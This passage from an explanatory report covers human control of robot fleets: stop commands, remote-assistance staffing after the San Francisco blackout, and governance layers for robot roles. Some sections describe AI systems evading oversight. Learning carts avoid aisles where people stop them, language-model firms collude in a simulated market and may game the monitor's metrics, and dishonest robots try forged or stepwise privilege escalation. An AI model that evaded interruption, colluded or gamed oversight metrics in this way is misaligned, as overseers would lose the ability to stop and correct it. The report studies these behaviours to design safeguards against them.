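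These duties will not apply directly to warehouse carts. The amending law of July 2026, also on EUR-Lex, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need to have the same machine assessed under both laws. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because workers can die when AI that protects them fails.

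The effect on safety depends on the rules the Commission writes. The provisions they must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. These rules might then require a vendor to supply a good stop button without requiring the warehouse to assign a capable person to use it. For drones, the amending law only requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

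### How stopping fails

Stopping robots can create a danger. If someone halts the carts in an aisle during a fire and two of them stop in front of the exit, they trap the people the stop was meant to protect. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that stopped driverless taxis had repeatedly got in the way of its crews. The operator can mark exits and fire lanes as places where no robot may remain. A cart that receives a stop command there would brake, check that its path is free and move slowly out of the way. The Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops allow for such "safeguard movements" and require that the stop not create additional risks.

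Robots that share a load can damage or drop it by stopping at different times. Suppose two carts carry a long beam at 2 m/s, and the stop command reaches one after 50 milliseconds and the other after 500. If both brake equally hard, the slower one travels 0.9 metres further:

2 m/s × 0.45 s = 0.9 metres

The carts can avoid this if the command specifies when to brake instead of taking effect on arrival. A command to brake half a second after it was sent gives both carts time to receive it. If their clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, one cart travels about 2 centimetres farther than the other before stopping. This method delays the cart that could have braked sooner, and it fails if one cart never receives the message. Each cart should therefore also brake when the force on the load changes suddenly.

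A lost connection is harder, because the supervisor's stop command can't arrive at all. The usual remedy is a regular signal that confirms the link, with each cart stopping by itself when the signal disappears. The Machinery Regulation requires this for remote-controlled machines. The operator has to choose how long the carts should wait. Suppose the fleet's 100 carts each receive five signals a second, and 1% of signals get lost at random. Over an eight-hour shift, the number of signals is:

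100 × 5 × 28,800 = 14.4 million

Suppose a fleet's carts should receive 14.4 million signals per shift, and each signal has an independent 1% chance of being lost. If a cart stops after three missing signals in a row, the fleet will have about 14 unnecessary stops per shift (14.4 million × 0.01³). If it waits for five, the fleet will have about one every 700 shifts. With the longer wait, a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 0.8 metres further before braking and stops within about 4 metres of losing the link. Real networks lose signals in bursts, so the operator should measure the losses before choosing how many missing signals trigger a stop.

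Qin and colleagues instead let each robot continue in an "isolated mode" when the shared coordination layer fails. This keeps deliveries moving, but in the warehouse, carts could keep working after the supervisor has lost the power to stop them. It also seems incompatible with the Machinery Regulation's rule that a machine must not operate without an active supervisory function. An isolated cart should stop, first finishing its current movement only if interrupting it would be dangerous. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the Pentagon's directive requires a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended to either request further input or break off. If the link is down, the system cannot request input, so it must break off.

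Revoking a robot's authority cannot replace a stop command either, because in the design by Qin and colleagues it takes effect only at the next request. In their simulation, carrying a package takes up to five seconds, so a cart moving at 2 m/s could travel another 10 metres if the supervisor revokes its authority just after it starts the task. The supervisor's screen should therefore label the two commands differently, for example "Stop now" and "Give no further jobs". Revocation belongs with suspensions and role changes, which need their own means of reversal.

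Restarting a stopped fleet can also be dangerous. If cart A's queue still contains an order to push when the supervisor releases the stop, the cart may carry out that order even though the worker has since moved. A stop should cancel all pending orders, and the planner should issue new ones based on the robots' current positions.

### When instructions conflict

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo pilots followed their system. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the systems' instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided,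 and all 71 people on board died.

German investigators concluded in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Russian crew had descended against the advice of their avoidance system. They also found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The systems' plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. International rules now require pilots to follow the avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise.

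The case is a good argument against always giving human commands priority. In a coordinated manoeuvre, each machine's movement is safe only because of what the other does. A person who overrides only one of them disrupts their joint plan without replacing it. In a drone group, an override during an avoidance manoeuvre should therefore change the movements of all the drones involved or of none.

In the warehouse, a cart's collision protection should have the highest priority, since it has the newest information about what is in front of the cart. No supervisor should be able to drive a cart into a person by remote command. A stop from any person or monitor should override every instruction to move, and the supervisor's instructions should override the planner's routes. The stop itself has to include moving away from an exit, because a separate instruction to move would rank below the stop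 and the cart would stay where it was.

Supervisors can also give conflicting commands. The Machinery Regulation requires that, when a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others except for their stop controls. Two supervisors then can't steer the same cart in different directions, but either can stop it. The cart should stay stopped until the supervisor who stopped it releases it or hands it over to a colleague.

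All vendors have to use the same order of priority, and the operator should set it before the fleet runs. People also need to see when it is in use. If a cart does not carry out an instruction because a monitor has halted the aisle, the supervisor's screen should show the reason immediately, or he may keep repeating the instruction as the controller did. Longo describes research systems that adjust a swarm's autonomy according to the operator's heart rate or brain activity, and warns that operators may not understand why the level has changed. Such a system might help a tired supervisor, but it should never change which command takes priority without telling him.

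### Fleets that learn from being stopped

Some robots learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and repeat those that raise their score. A stop usually lowers a cart's score, so the cart may learn to avoid places where people stop it. It might avoid an aisle with an attentive supervisor and use one where nobody intervenes. In a fleet, cart B can also learn from cart A's stops, for instance that B can deliver faster whenever someone halts A.

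*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions for preventing this. Interruptions must not keep the robots from trying all their possible actions, and what the robots learn from their experience must not depend on how often people interrupt them. A suitable learning rule is enough if every robot observes the actions of all the others. If each robot observes only its own actions, one robot cannot tell that another's unusual behaviour came from a stop. The remedy is to notify every robot of each interruption and have it discard what it experienced at that moment.

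These mathematical results about learning do not guarantee that a stop command works. The remedy also depends on every robot receiving the notice, so a lost message could leave one robot learning from the stop. The stop function should be fixed software that learning cannot alter. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if those changes could lead to danger.

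### An acceptance test

Before the first shift, and after any update that affects movement, communication or priorities, people who did not build the fleet should test whether they can stop it, using dummies instead of workers. The ten seconds to clear an exit, the 5-centimetre tolerance and the one second for the screen are assumptions. The other limits in the table follow from the calculations above or from the duty register.

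| Trial | Conditions | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dummy appears 3 m in front of a cart | Heaviest load; dry and wet floor, at the top speed allowed for each | Gap between cart and dummy | The cart never touches the dummy |
| Remote stop | Sent at random moments, including during a push, with the longest normal signal delay | Distance until the cart stands still | At most 3 m |
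| Monitor's halt | A dummy enters the aisle, sometimes in a reflective vest and sometimes in a dark coat | Time until every cart stands still | At most 3 s |
| Zone stop near an exit | Two carts in front of the exit | Time until the exit is clear | At most 10 s |
| Shared load | The stop command reaches two carts 0.45 s apart | Difference in stopping distance | At most 5 cm |
| Lost connection | Testers cut the network without warning, then restore it | Distance after the loss; movement after the return | At most 4 m; no movement until a person permits it |
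| Conflicting commands | The supervisor orders a cart to move while the monitor halts the aisle | The command the cart follows; the time until the screen shows why | The halt wins every time; at most 1 s |
| Supervisor's response | An unannounced alert during an ordinary shift | Time from the alert to the stop command | At most 10 s |

Testers should repeat each automatic trial 300 times. If a stop failed once in every hundred attempts, 300 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time:

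0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A perfect result therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Sixty trials are enough to test the supervisor's response, as in the field test of attribution methods, but only because no worker's safety should depend on him responding within seconds. Whether he can respond as quickly on a busy day depends on staffing and how many alerts reach him at once.

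A failure rate just under 1% is still too high for a single safeguard. If the fleet had to stop for people 20 times a day, the stop would fail about once every five days. The warehouse needs at least two safeguards, such as the cart's own sensor and the monitor's halt. If each failed once in a hundred attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. Testers should check that the failures are independent by cutting power and network connections that the safeguards share.

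If a cart needs more than 3 metres to stop, the operator can repair the brakes, shorten the signal delay or lower the speed, but should not relax the limit to let the cart pass. At 1 m/s, with the original signal delay and braking, the cart would stop within 1 metre.

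## Having enough people with enough time to intervene

A stop button that passes every acceptance test still gives nobody control over the fleet if the person who should press it is busy with another robot. In the warehouse, the supervisor saw the alert about the worker 90 seconds late. If each alert takes him a minute to handle, and he had half a minute left on one with another already waiting, he would have been 90 seconds late without making any mistake. Blaming him would then overlook his employer's decision about how many robots one person should supervise.

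### Estimating how many robots one person can supervise

Researchers call this number the fan-out. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed the usual estimate in the early 2000s:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a cart can work alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the supervisor can help nine other carts before the first one needs him again. The fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

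With ten carts, the supervisor is always busy, so the estimate is an upper limit rather than a sensible staffing level. Responding within ten seconds requires someone who is idle most of the time. Even two carts occupy him for about 12 minutes of every hour. If an alert about a person in the aisle arrives at a random moment, there is a one-in-five chance that he is busy, and he will usually need more than ten seconds to finish what he is doing.

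The estimate also leaves out the time people need to work out what is going on. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator with several drones. Including the time drones spend waiting for attention reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation.

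A more serious weakness is that the estimate works only if robots need help at different times. If a network fault stops all ten carts at once, the last one waits nine minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

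Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the answer before crossing. During one large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

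Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the company saw no notable problems. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the commission's rules classify as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that some of these stops had nothing to do with failed traffic lights, because traffic was also heavy. However, a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove on would still count towards the 96%.

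The city's account, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is more worrying. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers trying to clear up after the first queue then had to wait in a second one. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One of them was on the line for 53 minutes.

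The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so refusing new passengers did not quickly clear the cars already in the street. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the spike in requests, a Waymo car was already in the way of fire crews at the burning substation. One car can therefore block a critical site even when the total number of requests looks normal. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, because the city keeps these records for other purposes.

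Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stalled taxis blocked each other. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may then answer a request from a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but extra assistants cannot help any car that loses its connection altogether.

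Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have more context and send fewer requests. Both changes should help in another blackout, but less so in an earthquake or a flood, when many requests would be about other things. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities and that they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

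### What regulators did next

The utilities commission and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both looked into the blackout, the Cyprus Mail reported. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled at a commission conference on 9 January 2026, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed the number three weeks later. In February, SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with the city, and data on where cars stall and for how long.

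The DMV was already drafting new rules for driverless vehicles. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The rules add reporting duties for system failures and immobilised vehicles, and allow the DMV to restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must also respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders that clear driverless cars from an area (California DMV).

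California's new rules require a permit for people who drive a vehicle remotely. The DMV first proposed a permit for remote assistants too, but they now need only a valid driver's licence and training, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The 30-second limit covers how long dispatchers wait, but not how long cars queue for an assistant's help. Orders to leave an area could shorten that queue, but only if cars can follow them without an assistant. During the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling companies to keep their cars away from a building fire. At 5:43 p.m., dispatchers had to call Waymo because one of its cars was blocking the street.

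### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Each one answers a request and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next, which may come from any car.

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies that month. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that if a lorry receives no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo replied that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that its cars resolve most questions before an assistant responds. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

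*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need remote help. Waymo also considers its ratio of staff to vehicles a trade secret, although it publishes both totals. Without knowing how often vehicles request help, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are enough. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, and Markey has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

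### How a queue of requests grows

An illustration shows why the rate matters so much. The numbers of cars and assistants are Waymo's, but the other figures are invented. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds and each car sends one every 30 minutes:

capacity = 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute

normal load = 3,000 / 30 = 100 requests a minute

If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 100 has to wait. A manager looking at an ordinary month would conclude that the company had plenty of staff.

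Now suppose the rate doubles to 200 a minute. The queue grows by 60 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 600 are waiting, and a new request waits more than four minutes:

600 / 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

A problem in one city can double the fleet's rate of requests. If 500 cars in a blackout each send a request every four minutes and the other 2,500 send them at the normal rate, the total is 125 + 83 = 208 requests a minute.

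This calculation is slightly too pessimistic because a car waiting for an answer does not send new requests. The right-hand columns of the table account for this.

| Minutes after the rate doubles | Requests waiting, simple calculation | Wait for a new request | Requests waiting if stopped cars send no more | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 min | 255 | 1.8 min |
| 10 | 600 | 4.3 min | 438 | 3.1 min |
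| 20 | 1,200 | 8.6 min | 663 | 4.7 min |
| 30 | 1,800 | 12.9 min | 778 | 5.6 min |

On the more realistic assumption, the queue levels off at about 900 cars, but only because nearly a third of the fleet is standing still. The queue also takes longer to clear than to build up. When requests return to 100 a minute, the assistants can handle 40 more a minute than arrive, so clearing 600 waiting requests takes 15 minutes.

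Waymo's real queue will be shorter to the extent that cars resolve their own questions. But Waymo's assistants are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, so not all 70 are available for a sudden rush of one type, which would make the queue longer.

### Experiments on attention and trust

Software can help a supervisor by choosing which robot needs attention. An early test is by Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*. Their software watches a person manage a few robots and learns a score φ for how useful it would be to take over a robot in a given state *s*. It assumes that the person chooses robot *i* with the probability:

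P(*i*) = e^φ(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^φ(*s*ⱼ)

The score thus reflects comparisons between robots. If a person ignores a robot in trouble, it may be because another was in worse trouble. With a larger fleet, the software switches the person to whichever robot has the highest score.

Twelve participants guided simulated robots past hazards in a video game. Each first managed four robots to produce training data for the software, and then managed 12 robots with and without its help. The human-robot teams performed significantly better when the software made the choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the ease of the task at 4.50 with the software and 2.92 without it. But after seeing their results, they did not feel significantly more successful with the software than without it.

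In a separate test with a simulated operator, the software matched that operator's ideal choice 79% of the time. A simpler version, which learned only whether the operator had intervened in each state, matched it 32% of the time.

These results come from a small group with an average age of 21, playing a game in which mistakes could not injure anyone. A trial with real machines involved one of the researchers and at most three small robots. The method also scores each robot separately, on the assumption that they work in separate surroundings. In San Francisco, where cars blocked each other, it might have selected the car with the most obvious difficulty instead of one that would have freed five others by leaving.

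Swamy and colleagues also tried only highlighting the robot that needed help, but this confused people, who preferred automatic switching. Switching saves attention, but the supervisor may never look at a robot the software has wrongly passed over. Experiments on automation bias suggest this is a real risk. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had to watch the instruments themselves. A fleet that uses automatic switching therefore needs a separate alarm for robots that have stood still too long.

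People can also give a machine the wrong answer. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo, like the other companies, had said that its cars can reject bad advice. Evidently, the car's own checks do not always catch an assistant's mistake.

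Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Grouping alarms that have the same cause can reduce the number that a fleet's operators receive. During a blackout, one message that 300 cars are waiting at dark traffic lights in the same district is more useful than 300 separate messages.

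Grouping also lets the supervisor make one decision for many robots. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which an operator directs the fleet by adding or cancelling missions, changing their deadlines or priorities, and assigning particular robots to them. Software then forms teams and divides the work. In one simulated case, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. The operator has far fewer things to track when following missions instead of 80 robots, which makes the approach attractive for drone groups after a disaster. However, HECTOR does not find the robot that needs help, and its simulations do not replace testing with a tired supervisor during a real emergency.

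### What each remedy costs

The operator can hire more assistants. In the illustration, 200 requests a minute would need 100 assistants with no time to spare, 30 more than Waymo has. Each extra desk needs several people if someone must sit there day and night. At May Mobility, an assistant works six hours and 55 minutes of a day that lasts eight hours and 15 minutes, because of frequent breaks. With that schedule and a five-day week, one desk takes about five people:

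168 hours / (5 × 6.92 hours) ≈ 4.9

Staffing thirty desks would take nearly 150 people, not counting cover for holidays and sickness, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Longer shifts, such as the 12 hours Aurora's assistants work, reduce the number needed, but assistants may then be tired when a difficult request arrives. Assistants on call at home are cheaper, though they would have to log in within a few minutes to be of much use.

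An operator should not count on its existing staff to answer faster in an emergency, because a hurried assistant has less time to notice a school bus. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 210 requests a minute, enough for the doubled rate. Waymo already measures its assistants' handling time as well as their accuracy.

Designing robots that send fewer requests is cheaper in the long run. In 2022, about 90% of the remote interactions at Motional, another robotaxi developer, concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to better driving software. But with fewer requests, a person no longer checks decisions that designers once thought worth checking.

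Fewer requests improve the safety margin only if the operator keeps its staff. Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and that its staffing levels "will change accordingly". Suppose the normal load fell to 50 requests a minute and the company halved its staff to 35. If a blackout then added 100 requests a minute, the staff would receive 150 a minute but could handle only 70. The queue would grow by 80 a minute, compared with 60 with the original load and staffing.

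Another remedy is to reduce the number of cars in service automatically when the queue grows. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer taxis available if they have too much work. In the illustration, 70 assistants can serve only 2,100 cars at the doubled rate. The other 900 will stop whatever the company does, but it can park them at the kerb rather than let them stop in a junction. If it starts parking them as soon as a new request would wait one minute, it acts about two minutes and 20 seconds after the rate doubles. In San Francisco, the service was suspended 55 minutes after requests rose.

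Cars that slow down provide fewer rides, and a false alarm could leave passengers stranded. The cars also need places to park that they can reach without help. Warehouse carts can simply drive more slowly. If they need help about once every kilometre, halving their speed halves the number of requests per hour and shortens their braking distance, but the warehouse then moves half as many goods.

Regulators or operators can also limit the size of the fleet. Missy Cummings, the researcher behind the drone simulations, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University want robotaxi companies to need additional permits above a certain size, according to the Cyprus Mail. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A cap is easy to check, but it can reduce safety as well as cost money. Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries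 than human drivers in the same areas, and if that is right, passengers it cannot carry may take riskier rides with someone else. Because a blackout affects one district, a limit on the number of cars in each district would match the danger better than a company-wide cap.

In the warehouse, the operator can use a drill to find the right limit on carts per supervisor. It cuts the network during a normal shift to stop every cart at once, then measures how long the supervisor takes to deal with them all. If that takes 20 minutes and a stopped cart may block an aisle for at most five, the warehouse needs fewer carts or more supervisors.

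## Reversing decisions made by the fleet's own rules

Twenty minutes before the pallet fell, the governance layer moved the monitor role from M to N. If that was a mistake, a stop button could not have corrected it, because no robot was moving wrongly. Someone would have had to give the role back to M or close the aisle until a working robot was watching it. A reversal like this takes longer than a stop, but people had twenty minutes to make it, compared with the few seconds the worker needed to reach the pallet.

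### How a governance layer applies its rules

A governance layer assigns roles to robots and sets norms for what a robot in each role must, may or must not do. It compares the robots' behaviour with these norms. If it decides that a robot has violated one, it imposes a sanction and later restores the robot's standing.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, explain how to write norms that a program can apply. They use a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995 for the rules of human institutions. For the warehouse monitor it might give:

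| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | The holder of the monitor role |
| Force | Must |
| Action | Halt |
| Object | Every cart in the aisle |
| Condition | Within half a second of a person entering |
| Or else | The layer records a fault, and replaces the robot after three |

In this grammar, a statement without the last row, the "or else", is a norm rather than a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that instructions to an AI system usually have no "or else", so whether the system complies depends on how its developers trained it.

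The sanctions form a governance graph, a diagram of the standings a fleet member can have and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a condition that triggers it and a waiting period before it can happen again. With only two standings, active and suspended, the designer must choose about three settings, but a trivial fault has the same consequence as a serious one. Adding a warning raises the number of settings to about nine, and adding fines as well raises it to 18 or more. For the warehouse, a warning would probably be worth the extra settings, because someone could have checked M's camera after the first report against it, while it was still on duty.

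### From electronic institutions to robots

Computer scientists developed most of these ideas for software agents. Around 2000, Marc Esteva and colleagues began building electronic institutions, which specify the roles agents can take and the messages each role may send. A designer could draw an institution in an editor called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI then ran it, passing on permitted messages and applying sanctions. Agents in such a system can act only by sending messages, so the program that carries the messages can block any that break the rules.

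A robot can move without anyone's permission. Porfírio Silva and Pedro Lima proposed institutional robotics in 2007 to coordinate robots through institutions, a concept they took from economics. In 2014, José Pereira, Silva, Lima and Alcherio Martinoli wrote institutional rules as Petri nets, diagrams in which markers move from one state to the next when certain conditions hold. They tested them in simulations of up to 40 small robots that had to stay within wireless range of each other.

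From 2018, Stevan Tomic, Alicja Wasik and colleagues worked on connecting abstract norms to physical behaviour. A program can't check whether a robot is "watching the aisle" until someone defines this in terms of positions and sensor readings. Without a definition, N could be listed in that role while facing a wall. In the warehouse, the definition might require N to be within ten metres of the entrance with its camera facing the aisle.

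The governance graph, which Pierucci and colleagues published in January 2026, applies the same tradition to agents built on language models. It adds a public file of all the rules and a log of every decision made under them. Their paper proposes the graph, and they tested it separately.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A fleet can make a violation impossible, or it can penalize a robot after detecting one. For example, the locked gate prevented cart C from pushing the pallet, while M lost its role only after three reports of faults.

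*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) suggests choosing between these approaches according to how much harm a violation would cause and how reliable the checking software is. In an invented example, programs in an office building agree to reduce cooling for two hours in return for a payment. No agreement may let an occupied room exceed 28°C. The checking program predicts 27.5°C with a margin of error of one degree, and blocks the command because the room could reach 28.5°C. It accepts a milder plan with a prediction of 26.9°C, because even the worst case is just below the limit. The building's carbon limit is enforced afterwards through meter readings and sanctions, because one afternoon adds little carbon and the forecast is less certain.

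By the same reasoning, the warehouse should block any push towards a person, but it can use sanctions against a vendor whose carts keep occupying the charging points. Blocking can also fail, because a faulty sensor may stop harmless work or let a dangerous push through. Ghoroghi therefore wants the log to include the checker's calibration and margin of error, and wants people to hear appeals against wrongful refusals.

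Sanctions also affect robots differently from people. A cart with a fixed program will not drive better after a suspension, so the suspension protects others only while it lasts. A penalty can still change the behaviour of the cart's vendor or of software that adjusts its actions to raise a score.

### Testing governance graphs in a simulated market

The main experiment on governance graphs used software agents in a market, not robots. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same short title, describes a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products. The firms could raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the market so that each made mostly one product.

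The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, and another applied warnings, fines and suspensions from a governance graph. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. A firm could return to good standing by waiting for a sanction to expire or by competing properly for several rounds.

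Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among the six possible pairings of three models, including each model against itself. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made little difference on average, and with GPT-5 Mini running both firms, collusion was worse with the ban than without it. The graph reduced the average grade for all six combinations of models. It did so mostly through mild sanctions, with 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The program rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough.

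The improvement is large, but the fines may not account for all of it. The firms under the graph also received a notice each round with their current standing and advice to diversify their production. In addition, the program that imposed sanctions used some of the same measures of market concentration and specialisation as the final grade, so firms could have learned to satisfy those measures while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk for fixed thresholds in general.

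They give a condition under which sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

probability of a sanction × its cost ≥ gain from the violation

Suppose a vendor gains $100 a week because its carts take loads without claiming them, and the fleet catches this in one week out of five. The penalty must then be at least $500. The condition is useless against an accidental fault, such as a dirty lens on M, because nobody gains from the fault.

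The public rule file and the log may be more useful to a fleet than the fines. The file, called a manifest, lists every standing, every permitted move, the evidence each move requires and the size of each sanction. The program can make only those moves. Each log entry includes a hash of the manifest, so an investigator can tell which version of the rules was in force. She can also find the case and the evidence behind a sanction.

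The graph's paths back to good standing, however, are meant for a firm that did something wrong and has since improved, so they do not amount to a reversal. If M was never faulty, it should not have to wait for a suspension to expire, and the three reports should no longer count against it. If they still counted, the next false report could remove it again.

### Requiring an operator's signature for a role change

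A fleet can also prevent some bad decisions by requiring a person's approval. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a protocol for changing robots' roles, or "castes". Each role has a list of permitted actions, and the protocol treats a change differently depending on whether the robot gains or loses powers.

| Change | Who has to agree | Warehouse example |
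|---|---|---|
| The robot loses powers and gains none | A quorum of the fleet's robots | M goes on standby |
| The robot gains powers within limits the operator set beforehand | The operator | A cart starts carrying heavier loads |
| The robot enters a role the operator has reserved, or the change fits neither description above | The operator, after considering the individual case | N becomes the monitor |

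To gain more powers, a robot signs a request containing its old and new roles, the time, and the observation that justifies the change. A separate sensor must have signed the observation, so the robot cannot fabricate it. The other robots check the request against the limits. The operator then countersigns it, the robots add it to their logs, and the change takes effect.

For a loss of powers, the quorum replaces the operator's signature. In a fleet of *n* robots, the protocol tolerates *f* dishonest ones and requires *q* to agree:

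*f* = (*n* − 1) / 3, rounded down

*q* = (*n* + *f* + 1) / 2, rounded up

A fleet of ten robots can tolerate three dishonest ones and needs seven signatures to approve a demotion. At least four of those signatures must come from honest robots, so the dishonest ones cannot approve a demotion by themselves.

The protocol also prevents a robot from exceeding its limits in small steps. If a cart starts with loads of 20 kg and may go up by 30 kg, it can reach 50 kg but no more. Taking a lighter role in between does not raise this limit, because the protocol always measures the increase from the starting role.

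Qin and colleagues tested the protocol in simulated fleets. Removing powers took a median of 6.0 milliseconds with 10 robots and 17.7 with 100, compared with 2.1 and 4.8 without the protocol. They also tried four attacks 7,500 times each, including forged signatures and increases in small steps, and the protocol rejected every attempt, as its design requires. A simpler version that checked only the operator's signature accepted three of the four attacks every time. A signature alone is therefore weak protection if the signer does not check the limits and the evidence.

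Qin and colleagues' least realistic assumption is that a request takes 85 milliseconds to reach the operator's computer and return with a signature. A computer may be able to sign in that time, but nobody can read three fault reports that quickly. The ten-second limit for a person's response in the duty register is more than a hundred times as long.

The protocol lets the operator approve a certain amount of extra power in advance, so they don't have to review every request. This approval covered about 71% of requests in the main test, and 87% when the researchers doubled the allowance. The operator makes a real decision about these requests only when setting the limits. If the operator can't be reached, requests within the allowance still go through, and the rest wait or fail.

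In the warehouse, the protocol lets M go on standby within milliseconds because M only loses powers, but N's appointment has to wait for a person, which leaves the aisle unwatched in between. Qin and colleagues consider a loss of powers safer, and it does limit the harm M could do by acting, but it doesn't protect the worker who depends on M. The duty register's rule that M keeps watching until N accepts, or else the aisle closes, must therefore apply as well.

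The protocol does not check whether a correctly signed observation is true, and it accepts an old signed request if it is sent again. It also leaves withdrawing an approval to standard security practice. An operator who wanted to undo N's appointment would therefore need a separate procedure.

### Why a reversal is harder than a stop

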